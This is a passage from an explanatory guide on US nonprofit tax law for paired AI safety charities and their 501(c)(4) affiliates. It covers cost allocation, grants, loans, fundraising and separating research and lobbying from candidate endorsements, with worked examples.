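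Under this method, the subsidy counts first as grass roots lobbying, the category with the lower limit. If the charity with the policy director spends $2 million a year and has made the 501(h) election, it may spend $62,500 on grass roots lobbying. If its affiliate spent at least $45,000 on appeals to the public, the whole $45,000 subsidy would count as grass roots lobbying and use up 72% of the charity's limit.

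### Hours, salaries or floor space

Besides staff hours, Schadler accepts each organization's share of payroll or office space as a reasonable basis for dividing overhead. The choice can make a considerable difference. Suppose that $120,000 of the charity's overhead is rent and that $300,000 of its $1.5 million payroll pays for the affiliate's work. Suppose also that the affiliate has its own rooms in 10% of the office, the charity has 50%, and they share the other 40%. These office proportions come from a Nonprofit Law Blog example, which divides the shared space equally.

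| Method | Affiliate's share | Rent owed |
|---|---|---|
| Staff hours | 2,700 of 18,000 hours (15%) | $18,000 |
| Payroll | $300,000 of $1.5 million (20%) | $24,000 |
| Floor space | 10% plus half of 40% (30%) | $36,000 |

The payroll method produces a larger bill than the hours method here because the people who work for the affiliate are paid more than average. That may be fair for insurance or human resources, where costs tend to follow salaries. It is harder to justify for rent, since a policy director doesn't necessarily use more office space than a research assistant.

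Floor space is the natural measure for rent when the affiliate has its own rooms, but the result depends heavily on how the pair divides the common areas. If the affiliate uses the meeting rooms only 15% of the time, its share of them is 6% of the office, and its total share falls from 30% to 16%. It would then owe $19,200, close to the figure based on hours. If everyone works for both organizations and nobody has a separate room, hours are the obvious choice, and they are already on the time sheets.

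The IRS has no rule favoring any of these methods. A pair may use one for rent and another for software, as long as it records its reasons. It should choose the methods before it sees the year's figures, because switching each year to whichever method gives the affiliate the lowest bill would be hard to defend as reasonable.

### Monthly invoices and repayment

Lobbying comes in bursts, so an affiliate's share of costs can change sharply from month to month. In the example of the policy director, suppose that one month contains the deadline for a bill on AI testing and the other eleven are quiet:

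| | Ordinary month | Deadline month |
|---|---|---|
| Director's hours for the affiliate | 30 of 150 | 120 of 150 |
| Share of the director's monthly cost ($16,667) | $3,333 | $13,333 |
| All staff hours for the affiliate | 180 of 1,500 | 720 of 1,500 |
| Share of monthly overhead ($25,000) | $3,000 | $12,000 |
| **Invoice** | **$6,333** | **$25,333** |

The twelve invoices add up to the same $95,000. But if the affiliate paid in equal installments of $7,917 and the deadline fell in January, it would still owe the charity $17,417 at the end of that month and would not catch up until December. The charity would be paid in full for the year, but it would have given the affiliate an interest-free loan for most of it.

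The Alliance for Justice's guidance accompanying its template says that a social welfare organization should generally repay a charity within 30 to 60 days, though it acknowledges that the IRS has given no clear guidance on what is reasonable. The template is looser and allows quarterly payment, so monthly invoices fit the guidance better. If the charity pays a salary on 15 January and the social welfare organization settles its account on 31 March, the charity has waited 75 days, and no interest is due under the template until the payment is another 30 days late.

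Some cautious pairs have the social welfare organization pay the charity in advance, according to NLA. A deposit of $25,333 would cover the busiest month in the example, and the charity could deduct each invoice from it and ask for more when it runs low. This removes the risk of an accidental loan, but a new social welfare organization may not have the money. If it needs longer than 60 days to pay, Schadler recommends a formal loan on commercial terms, which has its own restrictions.

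### Benefits, leave and unpaid work

Even with accurate time sheets, the charity can bill too little if it applies them to the wrong cost. Suppose the policy director's $200,000 consists of a $160,000 salary and $40,000 in benefits and payroll taxes. If the charity bills a quarter of the salary alone, it recovers $40,000 and loses $10,000.

Paid leave causes a less visible error. The charity may pay the director for 2,080 hours a year (52 weeks of 40 hours), but vacation, holidays and sick days reduce the hours worked to 1,800. If the charity divides the affiliate's 450 hours by 2,080 instead of 1,800, the affiliate's share falls from 25% to 21.6%, and the charity bears the whole cost of the director's leave. The affiliate's bill is then $43,269. A charity that makes both mistakes bills $34,615, which is 31% too little. It can avoid them by dividing the full cost of employment by the hours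 worked.

Unpaid "volunteering" for the affiliate by a charity's salaried staff is harder to judge. According to the IRS's 2002 text, a charity's officials may take part in election campaigns as individuals, provided that they make clear they aren't speaking for the charity and don't use its money, facilities or staff. Under the same text, though, what employees do in the course of their jobs generally counts as the organization's own activity. The IRS does not appear to have published a rule for salaried employees who volunteer for their charity's affiliate.

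A research assistant who hands out leaflets for the affiliate on a Saturday is probably volunteering, but a policy director who works on a bill for the charity all day and then analyzes it for the affiliate that evening, on the charity's laptop, probably isn't. A salary doesn't cover a fixed number of hours, so it is hard to show that the charity paid for the afternoon but not the evening. If the director worked 1,800 hours for the charity and another 450 "unpaid" hours for the affiliate, the affiliate would receive 20% of the director's work, worth $40,000. It is safer for the charity to record those hours and bill the affiliate for them.

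## Moving money between the two organizations

When the social welfare organization pays for its share of the charity's staff, the payment is a purchase. A grant is a transfer of money without an equal return, and the rules for grants depend on which organization gives the money. The social welfare organization may give the charity any amount for any purpose the charity may pursue. The charity may make grants only for work that it could legally do itself, and it needs records of what the money paid for.

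### Grants from the charity

A charity can make a grant to another charity without much supervision, because both are subject to the same restrictions. When it funds a social welfare organization, which isn't subject to them, it has to write those restrictions into a contract. Schadler advises a written agreement that names a specific project, requires detailed reports and forbids campaign work. The grant should not pay for the affiliate's fundraising or general overhead. A charity could, for example, pay its affiliate to study how companies test AI models before releasing them.

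If the project involves no lobbying, the payment can be what Treasury calls a controlled grant. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires the charity to limit the grant to a specific project that furthers its own nonlobbying purposes, and to keep records showing that the affiliate used the money that way. A controlled grant does not count toward the lobbying ceiling of a charity that has made the 501(h) election. Schadler thinks a grant from any other charity should not count either if the agreement forbids lobbying, but the law for those charities is less clear.

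A controlled grant can still leave the affiliate with more money for lobbying. Fei and Gorovitz (2019), in *Practitioner Perspectives on Using § 501(c)(4) Organizations for Charitable Lobbying*, point out that a charity paying for its affiliate's other work can free the affiliate's own funds for lobbying. If the Center for Responsible Innovation (CRI) had agreed in advance to pay for the $542,000 of policy research that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) reported in 2024, ARI would have had up to $542,000 more to spend on lobbyists.

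Treasury's test is based on the project a grant pays for, regardless of what the affiliate would have done without the grant. The deductible gifts would therefore count as paying only for research, even though ARI's lobbying budget could grow by the full amount of the grant, which may look like a way around the no-subsidy principle.

A charity may also pay for its affiliate's lobbying, within its own lobbying ceiling. The lawyers Fei and Gorovitz say it should use unrestricted funds for this, so a gift made for technical research is not available. Each dollar granted for lobbying counts against the charity's ceiling, so the grant doesn't increase what the pair can spend on lobbying. Fei and Gorovitz conclude that an affiliate with no other funding would not be worth forming.

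The charity may not fund campaign work through grants, because it is not allowed to do any itself. Schadler extends the ban to money that "might in any way be used" for partisan work. If the affiliate endorses candidates, the charity should not give it any general support.

### A $200,000 grant on different terms

Suppose a charity that spends $7.16 million a year, including the grant, has made the 501(h) election. Its lobbying ceiling is $508,000, of which it may spend $127,000 on grass roots lobbying. It does no lobbying of its own. Its affiliate spends $150,000 a year on grass roots lobbying and $400,000 on direct lobbying. A $200,000 grant to the affiliate would count as follows:

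| Terms of the grant | Grass roots lobbying | Direct lobbying | Result for the charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| For a research project, with records | $0 | $0 | Ceiling untouched |
| For direct lobbying, with proof of how the affiliate spent it | $0 | $200,000 | Uses 39% of the ceiling |
| For lobbying, without proof of which kind | $200,000 | $0 | $73,000 over the grass roots limit; $18,250 in tax |
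| Unrestricted | $150,000 | $50,000 | $23,000 over the grass roots limit; $5,750 in tax |

Treasury presumes that a grant for lobbying pays for grass roots lobbying unless the charity can show that the affiliate spent it on direct lobbying. The charity in the third row may therefore owe tax on money that paid only for meetings in Congress. It could have avoided the tax by capping grass roots spending in the agreement and collecting receipts. An agreement to use the money for lobbying need not be in writing, so a conversation between the two organizations' directors could be enough to make a grant count as one for lobbying.

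An unrestricted grant counts the same way as an unpaid share of staff costs. It counts first as grass roots lobbying, up to the amount the affiliate spent on grass roots lobbying that year from all its funds, and then as direct lobbying, up to the amount it spent on direct lobbying. If the affiliate had spent only $60,000 on lobbying in total, only $60,000 of the grant would count as lobbying.

An unrestricted grant is the worst of the four choices, even though less of it may therefore count as lobbying than of a badly documented lobbying grant. The charity would have no evidence that the part not counted as lobbying served a charitable purpose. The regulation determines only how much of the grant counts as lobbying and expressly leaves open whether such a grant is consistent with the charity's exemption. The charity would also depend on its affiliate to measure the affiliate's own lobbying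 by the 501(h) definitions, which a social welfare organization otherwise has little reason to use.

The same method applies to goods and services that a charity provides for less than they are worth. If it gives its affiliate an opinion poll, the size of the transfer is the poll's cost or its market value, whichever is greater. Suppose the poll cost $30,000 and would sell for $20,000:

- If the affiliate pays nothing, the transfer is $30,000.
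- If it pays $5,000, the transfer is $25,000.
- If it pays the full market price of $20,000, there is no transfer to count.

There is an exception for anything a charity offers free or cheaply to the general public, as long as many unrelated people use it. For example, an affiliate can download the charity's free reports like anyone else.

### Saving grants for a later campaign

A lobbying grant counts toward the charity's annual lobbying limit in the year the charity makes it, but no law requires the affiliate to spend it that year. Fei and Gorovitz suggest that an affiliate could save several years of grants as a "war chest". This would suit AI policy, where several quiet years may come before a major bill. A charity that gave $200,000 a year for three years would leave its affiliate with $600,000 for one campaign, which is more than the charity's limit for a single year.

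The presumption about grass roots lobbying complicates this, because a charity cannot show that its affiliate spent a grant on direct lobbying until the affiliate has spent the money. It would be safer to assume that each year's grant will count as grass roots lobbying and keep it under $127,000, which would allow just under $381,000 over three years.

### Grants from the social welfare organization

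Schadler says that the social welfare organization can give the charity any amount of money without a written agreement, although both organizations should keep a record. Once the charity receives the money, the rules for charities apply, so it can't use the money for improper lobbying or campaign work.

The main objection to the social welfare organization giving money to the charity is practical, because nondeductible money is scarce and the gift turns money that could pay for unlimited lobbying into money that can't. Such a gift makes sense when the social welfare organization has more money than it can use, or when it wants research that the charity is better placed to do.

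### Loans

A charity that lends money to its affiliate on easy terms is making a gift. Schadler's conditions are those a bank might set:

- A written agreement with a fixed repayment date.
- Interest at the market rate.
- Adequate collateral, which could be the affiliate's membership list.
- Repayment on time, since a default would be evidence that the loan was really an improper transfer.

If a charity lends $100,000 for a year without interest when the market rate is 8%, it gives up $8,000. Under the transfer rules, that $8,000 would probably count as lobbying if the affiliate lobbies. If ARI's unexplained debt to CRI was a loan, it would need terms such as an interest rate and a repayment period, but the public returns do not give any.

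A charity may not lend money to support campaign work, even on good terms. Schadler cites a 1996 IRS memorandum about a charity that lent money to a related organization, which did both charitable and political work. The charity had taken no steps to keep the money out of politics. The IRS treated the loan as a political contribution and considered the interest rate irrelevant. In such a case, the charity can lose its tax exemption, and both the charity and the managers who approved the loan may owe tax.

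A loan from the social welfare organization to the charity needs none of these precautions, because the social welfare organization could have given the charity the money. Schadler still recommends a written agreement. Without one, the charity's repayment would look like an unexplained payment to a lobbying organization.

### Start-up money

A new social welfare organization rarely has collateral, so it usually can't borrow its first budget from the charity. A controlled grant could pay for its first research project but not for its office or fundraising, so most of the money has to come from other sources.

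Schadler suggests starting with the charity's individual donors, particularly those who already give as much as they can deduct and those who want more lobbying than the charity can do. The new organization has to rent the charity's mailing list at the price outsiders pay. In Schadler's example, the price is $75 per thousand names, so a list of 40,000 would cost $3,000. If the new organization has a list of equal value, the two can exchange names instead.

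Unions, trade associations and community foundations are other possible sources. Schadler adds corporations, which may be able to deduct a payment as a promotional expense. Fei and Gorovitz, however, say a corporate donor cannot deduct a gift as either a charitable contribution or a business expense. The two views are compatible if the company is buying publicity, such as its name on a conference program. A company that simply pays for lobbying should not expect a deduction.

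### Private foundations and donor-advised funds

A private foundation may fund a social welfare organization's research or education, but it may not fund its lobbying. Section 4945 of the tax code also requires the foundation to supervise the grant, a duty known as expenditure responsibility. The foundation has to:

- investigate the recipient before making the grant
- sign an agreement that limits the money to a charitable purpose and bars lobbying and campaign work
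- collect regular reports on the spending
- report the grant to the IRS on its own return

The recipient must keep the money in a separate fund. If the foundation skips these steps, it owes a 20% tax on the grant, or $40,000 on a $200,000 grant.

A grant to the charity in a pair is much easier to make. A foundation may give a public charity general support even if the charity lobbies, as long as the foundation and the charity have not agreed that the money will pay for lobbying. It may also fund a specific project, up to the part of the project's budget that is not for lobbying. If a $300,000 project on AI testing includes $50,000 of lobbying, the foundation can give up to $250,000.

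Some foundation money can therefore legally reach the affiliate's lobbyists. The foundation gives the charity general support, and the charity later decides to make a lobbying grant within its ceiling. Fei and Gorovitz count this access to foundation money among the main benefits of a pair. The charity must make this decision independently. If a foundation officer and the charity's director agree that the foundation's grant will pay for the affiliate's lobbyist, the foundation has made a taxable lobbying grant.

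Donor-advised funds face similar restrictions. The donor has already taken a deduction, and the money belongs to the charity that sponsors the fund. Section 4966 of the tax code taxes the sponsor at 20% on a grant to an organization that isn't a charity, unless the grant has a charitable purpose and the sponsor exercises expenditure responsibility. A sponsor could pay for a 501(c)(4)'s research project on those terms, but many sponsors refuse to do the paperwork. A donor with money in such a fund will usually find it simpler to support the 501(c)(3).

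### Separate grants to each half of a pair

A funder that can give to both organizations has good reason to make a separate grant to each. Money that goes straight to the social welfare organization doesn't count toward the charity's lobbying limit, and the charity doesn't have to supervise how it is spent. The funder can also decide how much to give each one.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants to the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, assesses the Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund separately. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) give these amounts, all for general support:

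| Round | Center for AI Safety | Center for AI Safety Action Fund |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $1,146,000 | $1,621,000 |
| 2025 | $289,000 | $772,000 |
| **Total** | **$1,435,000** | **$2,393,000** |

A single grant to the charity would not have worked as well as the Action Fund's 2024 recommendation. Under the 501(h) election, a charity can spend at most $1 million a year on lobbying before it owes tax, so the Center could not have passed on $1,621,000 for lobbying tax-free.

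These are recommendations, and actual payments can differ. In 2025 the Center had already received $433,911 in early grants, about $145,000 more than its final recommendation. The 2025 list also includes several companies, so Tallinn evidently has a way to pay recipients that aren't charities. The recommendations also included $288,000 in 2024 for the Center for AI Policy and $383,000 in 2025 for the Secure AI Project, both social welfare organizations with no known paired charity.

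The Survival and Flourishing Fund also advised other donors on where more money would help, simulating larger budgets for the round in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). With another $5 million to distribute, the Center and the Action Fund would each have received $90,000. With another $15 million, the Center would have received $290,000 and the Action Fund $840,000.

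Grants are easily credited to the wrong organization in a pair. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Center for AI Safety, Action Fund* records a further $1 million from Tallinn in 2024, in a separate round, and lists the Action Fund as the recipient. But the source entry it reproduces lists Center for AI Safety, Inc., which is the charity. The site's automated check still marked the record as confirmed because the group's name and the amount matched. It is therefore unclear which organization received the $1 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's tables could lead to a similar mistake because they list the Action Fund's legal name in a column headed "Receiving Charity".

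Open Philanthropy's Action Fund supported ARI, according to Impala, but it is unclear whether Open Philanthropy also supported CRI, so this is not a documented case of one funder funding both organizations.

Individual donors can divide their gifts too. Fei and Gorovitz suggest giving the charity only as much as the donor can deduct and the rest to the social welfare organization. Donors can generally deduct cash gifts to charities of up to 60% of their income in one year, so someone who earns $1 million and wants to give $800,000 could give $600,000 to the charity and $200,000 to its affiliate. Donors who give that much every year lose the least by splitting, because others could give the full amount to the charity and deduct the excess over up to five later years.

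### Joint appeals and separate donation pages

A pair may ask for money in a single letter if each organization pays its share of the cost. Schadler accepts an equal split when the letter gives both organizations about the same emphasis, or a split in proportion to the money each raises. Under the second method, if the charity raises $60,000 and its affiliate $30,000, the charity pays two thirds of the cost. The two should agree on the method in writing before they send the letter.

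The letter should describe each organization's work separately, so that donors know which gift pays for research and which for lobbying. Donors can then write a check to each. Schadler also allows donors to write one check to the social welfare organization and divide the gift on a reply card. Only the part for the charity is deductible.

An appeal for campaign money should never include the charity. The IRS has said it looks closely at joint fundraising to see whether a charity is lending its name or goodwill to work that charities are not allowed to do. If an AI safety pair wants to raise money for endorsements, the social welfare organization alone should send a separate letter.

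Federal law requires most social welfare organizations that normally take in more than $100,000 a year to state conspicuously in their fundraising appeals that gifts are not deductible as charitable contributions. The penalty for leaving out the notice is $1,000 a day, generally up to $10,000 a year. State fundraising rules apply to each organization separately, so the charity's registration does not cover its 501(c)(4) affiliate.

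A separate donation page for each organization is safer than a shared page with a menu. Each page should give the organization's full legal name, its tax status and what the money will pay for. The 501(c)(4)'s page should also state, beside the payment button, that gifts are not deductible as charitable contributions. The receipt should repeat the legal name, because a donor may check only the receipt when filing a tax return.

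### A check made out to the wrong organization

Suppose a donor wants to pay for lobbying but writes a $10,000 check to the charity. If the charity deposits the check and forwards the money to the 501(c)(4), the transfer would probably count toward the charity's lobbying ceiling, and the donor might claim a deduction for a gift that paid for lobbying. The charity should return the check without depositing it and ask for a new one made out to the 501(c)(4). If it has already deposited the check, it should refund the gift, tell the donor by letter not to deduct it, and keep a copy.

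The opposite mistake is less dangerous for the pair but can cost the donor money. If a donor who wants a deduction writes the check to the social welfare organization, that organization may legally give the $10,000 to the charity. But gifts to a social welfare organization aren't deductible as charitable contributions, and it isn't clear that forwarding the money makes this one deductible. A new check to the charity solves the problem if it arrives before the end of the donor's tax year.

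## Dividing research, lobbying and public statements

A pair that keeps its money and payroll in order still has to decide which organization publishes each report, attends each meeting and signs each statement. Suppose a charity that spends $7.16 million a year and has made the 501(h) election studies how AI models could help attackers break into power grids. The study costs $180,000 and concludes that a pending Senate bill requiring safety tests would reduce the risk. The pair then uses it in four ways:

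| Step | Who may act | Who pays | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the study | The charity | The charity | Dates of payments, and who received the study |
| Brief a congressional office | Either organization | The one the speaker represents | Who attended, what the speaker asked for, any written request |
| Cite the study in support of the bill | The social welfare organization, or the charity within its limit | The one that sends the message | Date of the first appeal to the public |
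| Advise a candidate | The social welfare organization; the charity may offer only what it offers every candidate | The social welfare organization | Whom the adviser worked for, and what the charity sent to each candidate |

### Publishing the study

The study takes a position on a bill, but publishing it isn't lobbying if it qualifies as nonpartisan analysis. Under Treasury regulations, a report that weighs the advantages and disadvantages of pesticides qualifies even if it calls for prompt regulation, but a "fact sheet" that leaves out the experiments contradicting its conclusion does not. The charity's study should therefore include any evidence that AI models give attackers little help and discuss what mandatory tests would cost.

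The charity also has to make the study available to more than one side. It can distribute the study through its website, newspapers and conferences, but it would lose the exception if it sent the study only to groups already campaigning for the bill. The study may name undecided senators on the committee but may not tell readers to write to them.

A series of publications can qualify as a whole even if each part is one-sided. In another of Treasury's examples, a group broadcasts one television program supporting pesticide laws and another opposing them. The pair qualifies if they air in comparable time slots, but not if one airs on Thursday evening and the other early on Sunday morning. If a charity times one part of a series to influence a particular bill, the cost of that part counts as lobbying.

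Paid ads for the study need more care. Treasury presumes that an ad is grass roots lobbying if it runs within two weeks before a vote on a highly publicized bill, expresses a view on the bill's general subject, and either mentions the bill or urges people to contact legislators about the subject. The charity can rebut this by showing that it regularly runs such ads regardless of the legislative calendar. The rule covers television, radio, billboards, and general-circulation newspapers and magazines. Its definition of mass media does not mention the internet.

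The charity also needs its own reason for doing the research. *Navigating the Gray*, a fact sheet from the Alliance for Justice's Bolder Advocacy training program, advises charities not to create a report solely for a 501(c)(4) to use. In its example, a health charity studies what cancer treatment costs young adults. The charity could use the study to educate the public or to lobby, but could not produce it merely so that a 501(c)(4) could compare candidates. A short memo explaining the charity's purpose, written before the research starts, would be useful evidence.

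### Briefing a congressional office

A researcher from the charity can present the findings to a senator's staff, including the conclusion about the bill, as long as the presentation is as balanced as the study. If the researcher asks the senator to support the bill, the meeting becomes direct lobbying. This is a minor problem if the charity has room under its lobbying limit, since two hours of a researcher's time at $100 an hour would use $200 of the $508,000 this charity may spend.

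The affiliate's lobbyist may ask for the senator's vote, and there is no limit on how much of this lobbying the affiliate can do. If the researcher attends the same meeting, it would be prudent to record the researcher's time as direct lobbying too, since the presentation helps make the case for that vote.

After the meeting, an aide might write to ask for more information. The request comes from one senator's office, so a reply that takes a view on the bill is direct lobbying unless it qualifies as nonpartisan analysis. The charity has more freedom when a committee requests technical advice in writing. Its answer doesn't have to be balanced, but it must be available to all the committee's members, according to the IRS's *Private foundation taxable expenditures*, which explains a rule that also applies to charities with the 501(h) election.

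The charity may include opinions if the committee asks for them or if they relate directly to what the committee requested. In the IRS's example, a committee considering a scholarship program asks a foundation how it selects its own students, and the foundation may add its views on whether the program is wise. If a committee asks an AI safety charity how it tests models, the charity could add that Congress should require such tests, but a paragraph opposing chip exports would probably fall outside the exception.

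If the charity testifies for or against a bill on its own initiative, the testimony is direct lobbying. News coverage of the testimony does not make it grass roots lobbying.

### Using the study to support a bill

The affiliate can cite a study that the charity has published for its own purposes, and it pays for its own emails, printing and staff time. But its campaign can change how the charity has to count the original research. Alliance for Justice's *The “Subsequent Use” Rule* (2026) explains that a charity with the 501(h) election must count research costs as grass roots lobbying if all four of these conditions are met:

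- The study expresses a view on specific legislation but doesn't directly call on readers to act.
- A later message combines the study with a direct call to action, which means more than naming undecided legislators.
- The charity did not have a primary purpose other than lobbying when it prepared the study.
- The charity paid the costs less than six months before the first such message.

The costs include staff time, consultants, printing and a share of overhead. A study that takes no view on any bill doesn't meet the first condition, so its costs don't count as lobbying, however the affiliate uses it.

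Direct lobbying never triggers the rule, so the affiliate's lobbyists could give the study to every senator. Treasury also gives an example about technical standards, which could matter to AI safety groups that write them. In the example, an organization develops a safety code for electrical wiring that professionals widely use, and it sometimes lobbies states to make the code law. Only the costs of that lobbying count as lobbying, because the organization developed the code to promote safety.

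Suppose the charity pays for its power grid study at $30,000 a month from January to June and sends it to only 50 specialists. The affiliate later emails it to 40,000 people and asks them to call their senators. If the IRS concludes that the charity prepared the study mainly for lobbying, the date of the first email determines how much of the cost counts:

| First email | Costs that count | Share of the charity's $127,000 grass roots limit |
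|---|---|---|
| 1 September | March to June: $120,000 | 94% |
| 1 November | May and June: $60,000 | 47% |
| 1 January | None | 0% |

The payment date matters, so a printer's bill that the charity paid in August would still count in January.

Waiting six months may be impractical when a bill is moving quickly. The charity can protect itself sooner by distributing the study widely, without a call to action, before or at the same time as the affiliate's appeal. Treasury gives the example of an organization that spends $5,000 on a report about illegal drugs, mainly for use in a lobbying campaign. If the organization only keeps copies at its office before mailing the report to 10,000 people with a lobbying letter, the cost of the report counts as lobbying. If it first sends the report to universities and newspapers and advertises it in its newsletter, only the costs of the mailing count.

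The distribution of a nonpartisan analysis has to be substantial by the normal standards for similar research, while a one-sided report has to reach at least as many people as the lobbying message. The charity would need to send a one-sided version of its study to about 40,000 people. Treasury gives no rule for counting visits to a web page.

If the study's distribution is too small, the IRS considers all the circumstances, including who used the study for lobbying. Use by an unrelated group rarely causes trouble, because the IRS would need clear and convincing evidence, including evidence that the two groups cooperated. Paired organizations can't count on this protection. Alliance for Justice describes unrelated organizations as having, for example, no interlocking boards or shared staff, so two that share staff may be related under this rule even if they aren't on Form 990.

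Treasury's rule is less clear when the affiliate's email quotes one finding without attaching the study. The rule covers materials "accompanied by" a direct call to action, which describes an attachment better than a quotation. A pair that plans a public campaign for a bill like California's SB 1047 can avoid the question by publishing the research widely from the start.

### Advising a candidate

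Suppose a Senate candidate's campaign asks the charity's research director for help with a speech on AI. The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 2007–41* (2007), still listed in the agency's *Published guidance on political campaign activity of 501(c)(3) organizations*, gives 21 examples of how the campaign ban applies. The closest guidance in the ruling concerns candidates who speak at a charity's events. The charity should give everyone running for the same office an equal opportunity to speak, and a slot at a sparsely attended meeting is not equal to one at a popular annual banquet.

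By analogy, the charity can send the candidate its published study and offer every opponent the same briefing. The research director should not write the speech or suggest how to attack an opponent's record. The affiliate may help a candidate it prefers as part of its secondary campaign work, but it should consult an election lawyer first, because free professional help could count as a prohibited contribution to a federal candidate.

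A senator running for re-election is both a legislator and a candidate. The charity can keep briefing the senator's official staff about the bill, but it should treat a request from the campaign like one from any other candidate.

### Names, email lists and social media

Schadler accepts similar names and logos but advises paired organizations to keep them distinguishable and avoid identical acronyms. UT Law CLE notes that a charity arguably subsidizes a new affiliate by letting it use a respected name, although the IRS's 2000 training text suggests that similar names are acceptable. Journalists may still attribute an affiliate's endorsement to the charity. Each press release should give the full legal name of the organization that issued it, and the charity should ask journalists to correct such errors and keep copies of the requests.

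The charity's email list is also an asset, which it may rent to the affiliate, exchange, or share free for a charitable purpose, such as distributing an educational study. But UT Law CLE warns that even charging market rent may not remove all doubt if the charity refuses to rent the list to anyone else. If the two organizations build a list together and divide the cost fairly, each can own it.

The affiliate can give its mailing list to the charity for free. Alliance for Justice's *Coalition Checklist* says the charity must first make sure the list contains no partisan information, such as which candidate each person is likely to support. Both organizations must also keep the privacy promises they made when they collected the addresses.

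The same guide advises a charity to post only what it could lawfully say itself. Separate social media accounts make this easier, but a charity that reposts its affiliate's appeal to call senators is probably doing a little grass roots lobbying. If it reposts a candidate endorsement, it risks breaking the ban on campaigning for candidates.

### The shared-website ruling

An IRS ruling released on 20 February 2009 shows how a shared website can get a charity into trouble. Caplin & Drysdale's *IRS Articulates New Standards for Nonprofit Websites* (2009), a law firm's analysis, describes a charity that shared an office, employees and some directors with its 501(c)(4) affiliate. After the affiliate's website had technical problems for several years, the organizations' web providers advised moving its pages to the charity's site. The two organizations took legal advice on how to run the shared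 site.

The affiliate's pages formed a separate part of the site and showed its own logo and address. Some contained candidate questionnaires and endorsements. But the charity's banner, logo and copyright notice also appeared on every page, and the "About Us" link led to a description of the charity. The IRS found the affiliate's pages "virtually indistinguishable" from the site's other pages, as Wiley Rein's *Shared Website Is Prohibited Political Intervention by 501(c)(3) Exempt Organization* (2009) reports. The IRS concluded that the charity had distributed the endorsements.

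The affiliate had paid its share of the website's costs, but the IRS still treated the endorsements as the charity's own statements. Repayment prevents the charity from subsidizing its affiliate, but a charity may not make such endorsements regardless of who pays. The IRS relied on one of its examples from 2007, in which a university president endorses a candidate in the alumni newsletter and personally pays for the column. The endorsement is still the university's because the newsletter is an official publication.

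Caplin & Drysdale criticize the ruling for replacing the test in *Regan* with a judgment about a website's "look and feel". The two organizations were separate and divided their costs, which was all the Supreme Court thought the IRS required. The charity also explained that its website operator insisted on the banner. The criticism has force, because the affiliate's logo and address did tell readers whose pages they were. But *Regan* was about who paid for lobbying, and the Court did not consider endorsements that appeared under a charity's banner. The ruling isn't a precedent for other charities, but complying with it is cheap:

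| Feature | Site in the ruling | Safer shared site |
|---|---|---|
| Charity's banner, logo and address | On every page | Only on the charity's pages |
| "About Us" and similar links | Led to the charity | Lead to the organization whose page it is |
| Copyright notice and disclaimer | The charity's on every page | Each organization's own |
| Design | Nearly the same throughout | Clearly different for each organization |
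| Costs | Each paid its share | Each pays its share |

Schadler says it is unclear how the IRS would view even the safer version of a shared website. Sharing a site works well if the affiliate only lobbies, but an affiliate that endorses candidates should have its own. If the pair can afford only one site, the affiliate could own it and post material about the charity's work, since a social welfare organization may publish anything a charity may.

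### Links to the affiliate's home page

Separate websites can still link to each other. *Political Campaign Activity on the Internet* (Ramirez, 2008), a directive from the head of the IRS's examinations of exempt organizations, told agents not to pursue cases "at this time" over a link from a charity's site to the home page of a related 501(c)(4). The directive cites *Regan*, particularly Justice Blackmun's emphasis on the formal separation between the two organizations.

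The policy was provisional. In *2008 Political Campaign Season*, the letter that led to the directive, Lerner (2008) said the policy would apply while the IRS developed its legal analysis. The IRS does not appear to have announced a final position, so the directive gives charities some reassurance but may not protect them permanently.

The directive also covers only links to a home page. A link straight to a list of endorsements, or one inviting readers to see "our endorsed candidates", could still cause trouble. The IRS considers how many clicks separate a charity's site from campaign material. The charity should give the link a neutral label, such as the affiliate's name, and the affiliate should keep endorsements off its home page. The charity also has to check its links regularly, because the linked material can change.

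### Speaking for two organizations

An executive who works for both organizations should say at the start of a meeting or interview which one they represent, and use that organization's email address, letterhead and time sheet. A mistake about lobbying mainly affects which organization pays and whether the time counts toward the charity's limit, but a mistake about a candidate endorsement can mean the charity has broken the law.

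The IRS lets a charity's leaders support candidates as individuals. In one example, a hospital's chief executive appears in a candidate's newspaper ad, which gives the executive's title "for identification purposes only". In another, a minister endorses a candidate at the candidate's headquarters, and a newspaper names the minister's church. Neither charity has intervened in the campaign. A charity does intervene if its chairman uses one of its regular meetings to urge people to vote for a candidate.

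These examples concern leaders who speak for themselves. An executive who endorses a candidate on the affiliate's behalf should take the same precautions and make the endorsement at the affiliate's event, on time the affiliate pays for. Some risk remains if the charity legally employs the executive, because the IRS objected in its 2020 ruling to campaign work by a charity's employees even when the charity is fully repaid.

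Interviews make it harder to keep the two organizations' statements separate. If a reporter calls about the charity's power grid study and then asks which candidate has the best AI policy, an executive who works for both organizations should decline to answer. If the executive started speaking for the 501(c)(4) mid-call, the reporter would have to decide which organization made the endorsement.

### What changes near an election

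The campaign ban applies all year, but ordinary advocacy can look more like campaigning as an election approaches. A voter guide that compares candidates' positions with the charity's own is an obvious risk. According to Ramirez, the risk remains even if the candidates' positions and the charity's appear on different parts of its website, or if one set isn't online. The IRS looks at the timing of the two, how close together they are and whether one refers to the other.

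An AI safety charity that calls for mandatory testing should think carefully before publishing a table showing which candidates agree. Lerner says that a single-issue leaflet can become campaign intervention because of how a charity distributes it, even if the text doesn't mention a candidate.

Efforts to increase turnout carry a similar risk. In an IRS example of campaign intervention, an environmental charity calls voters before an election in which the challenger is attacking the incumbent's environmental record. It asks for their views, then offers a ride to the polls only to those who agree with the challenger. A charity that called voters about AI could make the same mistake by reminding only supporters of regulation to vote.

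The charity can continue its work after its affiliate endorses candidates. Schadler describes a charity that has run a clean energy education program for two years when its affiliate begins endorsing candidates with good energy records. The overlap should be safe because the charity has its own reasons for the program and the affiliate uses different slogans. An AI safety charity would be in a weaker position if it launched its first advertising campaign a month before an election, in the one state where its affiliate had endorsed a Senate candidate.

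The affiliate should not use the charity's voting records or educational materials in its campaign work. Bolder Advocacy advises that the charity's staff may hear a broad description of the affiliate's election plans but should not spend the charity's money helping make them.

### A joint press release by the charity's chief scientist

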